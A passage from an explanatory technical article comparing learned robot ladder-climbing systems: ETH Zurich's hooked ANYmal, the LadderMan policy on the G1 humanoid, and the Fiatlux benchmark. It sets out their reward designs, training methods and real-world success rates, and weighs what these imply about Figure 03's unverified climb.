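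Figure 03 may still be the first humanoid with five-fingered hands to climb a ladder using a learned policy and cameras. Nobody can check this until Figure confirms how it trained the robot and whether the robot used its cameras to place its hands and feet.

### ETH Zurich's four-legged climber

A four-legged robot made the first fast learned climb in this literature. In 2024, Vogel and colleagues at ETH Zurich used reinforcement learning to train ANYmal, a commercial inspection robot, to climb. They replaced its round rubber feet with hooks that could both push and pull on a rung.

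The first of two policies, the *teacher*, practised in simulation with perfect information, including the ladder's exact position, the friction and the force on each foot. A real robot cannot measure all of this, so the second policy, the *student*, then learned to produce the same actions from noisy measurements. It used a memory to estimate the missing information. For example, if a foot touched a rung slightly higher than expected, the student could correct its estimate of the ladder's position.

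Early practice on narrow rungs is almost useless, because a fall at the very start gives little information about how to climb better. The researchers therefore started with broad, flat rungs and narrowed them as the simulated robots improved, ending with rungs 5 cm thick. Training took about four and a half days on one graphics card.

The real robot climbed a ladder with five rungs, 30 cm apart. It succeeded in all four attempts at 70°, all four at 80° and two of three at 90°. In the failed attempt, parts on the robot's underside that were missing from the simulation hit the top rung, and the researchers stopped testing at that angle. The overall success rate was 91% (10 of 11 attempts), with a 95% lower confidence bound of about 64%. The robot averaged 0.44 metres per second, or about 0.7 seconds per rung.

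The robot relied on a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras fixed around the room, to measure the ladder's position and inclination during the climb. The researchers measured the ladder's width, rung spacing and rung thickness by hand and entered the numbers. heise online's *ETH Zurich* reported that the researchers wanted to do without motion capture next.

In simulations with noisy measurements and random pushes, the robot succeeded 96% of the time with hooks and 81% with ball-shaped feet. Without the noise and pushes, both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time. The better grip therefore helped mainly by letting the robot tolerate errors. This is relevant to other climbing robots because one that has to find the rungs with its own cameras will make more errors than one that uses motion capture.

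### How LadderMan learned to climb

Zhao and colleagues did without the motion capture and the measured dimensions. Their robot, the G1, is 1.3 m tall and has 29 joints. They did not modify its body, and one policy controlled it on every ladder.

Motion tracking normally requires many recordings because a person moves differently on each ladder. The researchers recorded only one climb, by a person on a ladder at 65.5° with rungs 24.8 cm apart, and manually marked when each hand and foot was on a rung. The difficulty was generalizing from this climb to ladders with other dimensions.

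Learning to climb every ladder at once proved difficult, so the researchers first trained several *expert* policies in simulation, each for one combination of inclination and rung spacing. They randomly varied the inclination by up to 1° and the spacing by up to 1 cm to keep each expert from depending on exact values. The experts also received the ladder's true position relative to the pelvis, so at this stage they had to learn only how to climb, not how to find the rungs.

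**Looser tracking for the upper body.** If the rungs are further apart than in the recording, a robot that copies the recorded arm positions exactly will reach for empty air. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a reward that is less strict about the upper body:

reward = (ω/2) exp(−σ*e*ᵤ/2) + ω exp(−σ*e*ₗ)

Here *e*ᵤ and *e*ₗ are the upper and lower body's differences from the recording, ω is the weight of the lower-body reward and σ determines how strict that reward is. For body position, the researchers' settings correspond to ω = 2 and σ = 2. An error of 0.5 then reduces the upper-body reward from 1 to 0.61 and the lower-body reward from 2 to 0.74. The same error lowers the reward about three times as much in the legs as in the arms, so the robot keeps the recorded leg movements and adapts its reach.

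**A reward for touching the right rung.** Looser tracking allows the arms to move differently, but it doesn't specify where they should go. The program therefore calculated a target point on the simulated ladder for each hand and foot. Whenever the recorded climber had that limb on a rung, the robot earned:

contact reward = 0.3 exp(−distance/0.3)

With the distance in metres, a limb 30 cm from its target earns 37% of the maximum, and one 3 cm away earns 90%. This reward guides a limb towards the correct rung, but a near miss earns almost as much as a good foothold. A miss is still worse in the simulation because the robot may fall. The program also ended any attempt in which the robot lost a required contact for more than 30 consecutive steps, which stopped it from earning more reward. Another reward kept the pelvis close to its intended path up the ladder.

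A comparison of training methods shows that these additions mattered. The researchers trained experts for three ladders and recorded whether each learned to climb.

| Training method | 55°, 20 cm spacing | 65.5°, 24.8 cm (as recorded) | 70°, 30 cm spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion tracking | No | Yes | No |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full method without the contact reward | No | Yes | No |
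| Full method without the climbing reward | Yes | Yes | No |

Ordinary motion tracking worked only on the ladder in the recording. Figure also trained the original S0 by motion tracking. If its recordings included a climb, S0 might have learned to climb a similar ladder, but it probably wouldn't have learned to climb a range of ladders without rewards of this kind.

**One policy that uses a camera.** The experts rely on information that a real robot can't measure, and the robot has no way to determine in advance which expert it needs. The researchers therefore trained a single policy to imitate all of them using only depth images, proprioception and a command to go up or down. In this method, called *DAgger*, the new policy controls the simulated robot while the experts supply the actions they would have taken. The training data therefore includes corrections to the new policy's own mistakes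 as well as examples of perfect climbs.

Imitation alone was not enough, because no expert covered the ladders in between and small errors could build up. The researchers added reinforcement learning and trained the policy to minimise:

total loss = *L*_RL + λ*D*

*L*_RL falls as the policy earns more reward, and *D* measures how much its actions differ from the expert's. The weight λ starts high and gradually falls, so the policy mostly copies the experts early in training. Later it can depart from them when another movement keeps the robot on the ladder more reliably.

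The robot's depth camera produced images with missing pixels and false distances, which can hide a thin rung. The researchers turned off the camera's infrared projector and gave its two greyscale images to Fast-FoundationStereo, a stereo network that other researchers had trained on general scenes. Its output looked enough like the simulated depth images that they had to add only light noise during training. Adding realistic versions of every camera fault to the simulation would have taken a lot of tuning.

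**Training with only the rungs visible.** Real ladders have handrails, braces and supports in many shapes. A policy might learn to use a rail as a landmark and then fail on a ladder whose rails look different. In *rung-focused masking*, the training program removes everything except the rungs from the depth image with a probability of 10%, so the policy has to learn to climb from the rungs alone.

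The finished policy ran 50 times a second on the robot's own computer. The stereo network ran on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, so a robot that did all its computing onboard would need a more efficient version of the network or better hardware.

The policy's depth image had only 60 by 80 pixels. Yang and colleagues, who compared their own cameras with this type, give its vertical field of view as about 58°. If the small image covers all of it, a 3 cm rung one metre away is less than two pixels high. The policy received joint readings from only the last eight steps, or 0.16 seconds, and no touch readings. It may still have been able to detect load indirectly, because it also received its recent commands, and a joint under load stays further from its commanded position.

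### How well LadderMan climbed

The researchers tested the policy on three real ladders without further training. Ladder A was the one in the recording. They made ten attempts on each ladder, starting the robot from slightly different positions, and repeated the test with parts of the method removed.

| | Ladder A | Ladder B | Ladder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination | 65.5° | 69.2° | 64.8° |
| Rung spacing | 24.8 cm | 23.1 cm | 25.5 cm |
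| Rung depth | 8 cm | 8 cm | 20 cm |
| Successes, full method | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Camera's own depth images | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| No rung-focused masking | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The full method succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, or 73%. The robot attempted each of the three ladders only ten times, so the 95% lower bounds on its success rates are about 61%, 30% and 39%. It could climb ladders it had never practised on in reality, but it failed far too often to work above people.

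Removing any of the three components made the policy almost useless on ladders other than Ladder A. The masking result is the most surprising because the program hid the rest of the ladder in only a tenth of cases, yet the robot never succeeded without masking. Evidently, a policy can perform well in simulation while depending on details that real ladders don't share.

On Ladder A, the robot climbed up three rungs and down three in 19.3 seconds, compared with 18.2 seconds for a person. Across the three ladders, it averaged about 3.4 seconds per rung, compared with 3.2 for two human volunteers. The robot was about 25 times as fast as the humanoid that needed seven minutes for five rungs.

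The simulated tests covered 24 combinations of ladder inclination (55° to 70°) and rung spacing (20 to 30 cm), with 100 attempts at each. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time between 55° and 65° when the rungs were 24 to 28 cm apart. Near the edges of the tested range, its success rate averaged about 57%.

Simulation seems to have overstated the real success rate. Ladder C is within the range where the simulated rate was above 95%, but the real robot succeeded only seven times in ten. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The unusually deep rungs may partly explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues also found that simplified shapes for the robot's shins, hands and feet made simulated contacts unrealistic, and that these small errors could add up to a failed climb. Yang and colleagues reported a similar problem with a miniature humanoid,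 which sometimes failed to climb over a real wall using movements that had worked in simulation.

The researchers also tested a policy that received no images and just tracked the recorded climb while keeping the robot balanced. In simulation, it succeeded 49% of the time on ladders with dimensions close to those of the recorded one, and almost never on most others.

A blind policy with a 49% success rate would have an 87% chance of at least one success in three attempts. If Figure had trained a robot on a recording from the same ladder, it could probably have filmed a successful climb without using the robot's cameras. A video of one ladder therefore can't show that the cameras guided the robot. A few climbs on ladders with different spacing would be strong evidence that they did.

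The real ladders in LadderMan were also relatively easy to climb. All three were set at angles typical of ship's ladders, and their rungs were at least 8 cm deep, several times the depth of a typical round rung. At these angles, the robot in the earlier static example would push with its hands instead of pulling, which suited the G1 because it had no dexterous hands. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of such hands and the lack of vertical ladders as their system's main limitations. The simulated tests included round rungs, but the researchers did not report separate success rates for them.

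### Why general controllers struggled on ladders

Two studies of the G1 suggest that it would be difficult for a controller trained on ordinary movements to climb a ladder without special practice.

Zhao and colleagues had their robot climb to the top of a ladder, then handed control to TWIST2, a general policy for whole-body teleoperation. The robot often lost its balance. It stayed stable with a policy they had trained specifically for work on a ladder, in which one network controlled the lower body and another followed the operator's arm movements. With this policy, an operator could use the robot to straighten a painting or replace a light bulb.

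*Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests published in September, divides the job of changing a light bulb into 12 parts. The robot has to move a step-ladder into place, climb it, swap the bulb, come down and throw the old bulb away. Operators wearing headsets moved the simulated robot's arms, while a general whole-body controller turned their leg movements into balanced steps. The operators completed each of the eight non-climbing parts at least ten times but never completed any of the four climbing parts, although the robot could stand on the ladder and hold on when the researchers placed it there.

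This makes it less likely that a person controlled Figure 03 by copying movements limb by limb. It doesn't rule out teleoperation, because an operator could send "up" and "down" to a policy that can already climb, as with LadderMan. The operators may also have failed because their equipment gave them a poor sense of where the feet were. Figure has its own controller and may have better equipment.

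*Fiatlux* also includes three automatic controllers, none of which completed any part of the job. Their failure is weak evidence about what trained robots can do, because one commanded no movement, one moved at random, and the third was a general-purpose robot model that had not been trained for these tasks. LadderMan had already shown that the same type of robot could climb with a policy trained on ladders.

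Bushuyeu and colleagues included a way to train such a policy. Their formula gives a large reward for each new height the robot reaches and much smaller ones for keeping its hands and feet on the ladder. It penalizes swaying, wobbling and falling. The G1 has no touch sensors in its feet, so the policy receives an estimate of the force on each foot based on ankle torque. Figure 03 might sense its footholds in a similar way.

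Cameras can also play a smaller part in a climb than they did in LadderMan. Yang and colleagues designed body positions for their miniature humanoid by hand and trained a separate policy for each type of obstacle. The robot used camera images only to choose which policy to run, ten times a second. Once it had started to climb a platform or wall, its policy worked without images. To an observer, the robot would appear to recognise an obstacle and use its cameras to guide every movement.

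### How Figure 03 compares with the published systems

The table compares the two learned ladder climbers with Figure 03. For Figure 03's training, it lists what Figure has published about Helix in general, because the company has not described any training for the climb.

| | ANYmal, 2024 | LadderMan's G1, 2026 | Figure 03, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Four-legged | Humanoid, 1.3 m | Humanoid, 1.73 m |
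| Hands or feet that hold the ladder | Hooks | Unmodified arms without dexterous hands | Five-fingered hands |
| How it located the ladder | Motion capture and measured dimensions | One stereo camera | Not disclosed; has stereo head cameras and palm cameras |
| Touch sensors used | None | None | Not disclosed; has fingertip sensors |
| Training | Reinforcement learning on simulated ladders, then imitation of a teacher | One recorded climb, experts for different ladders, then one camera-guided policy | Over 1,000 hours of human movement, then simulated terrain with camera input |
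| Steepest real ladder with a published result | 90° | 69.2° | Not disclosed |
| Published real results | 10 of 11 | 22 of 30 | One successful climb on video |

A rung spacing of 30 cm is 23% of the G1's height but only 17% of Figure 03's, so Figure 03 doesn't have to raise its feet as far relative to its body. But it needs much stronger joints. If Figure 03 were an exact enlargement of the G1, it would weigh about 2.4 times as much, and its joints would need about 3.1 times the torque to hold the same posture. A fall would also do more damage, so finding the simulation's errors by testing on the real robot would be more expensive.

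By April, Figure already had most of the general ingredients that LadderMan used, including recordings of human movement, large-scale simulation and a policy that used stereo images. LadderMan did not require enormous resources, since each expert trained on a single graphics card with 4,096 simulated robots. So Figure could have done something similar before August.

However, Figure having what this method requires doesn't show that it used the method. The company could have measured its ladder and planned the motion, as HRP-2's engineers did, and then used a learned policy to follow the plan. It could also have trained a blind policy on one recording, or a camera-guided policy on thousands of ladders. TechRepublic's report that the climb was not scripted counts against a simple replay, but it doesn't distinguish between the blind and camera-guided policies.

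The published experiments are least informative about Figure 03's hands. LadderMan did not need to grip, and ANYmal's hooks had no fingers to close. If Figure's ladder was shallow, Figure 03 could have used its hands much as the G1 did. If the ladder was vertical, ANYmal's results at 90° make it plausible that the fingers stayed in a fixed hook. Figure would then not have had to train the policy when to open and close each hand, which is a harder problem.
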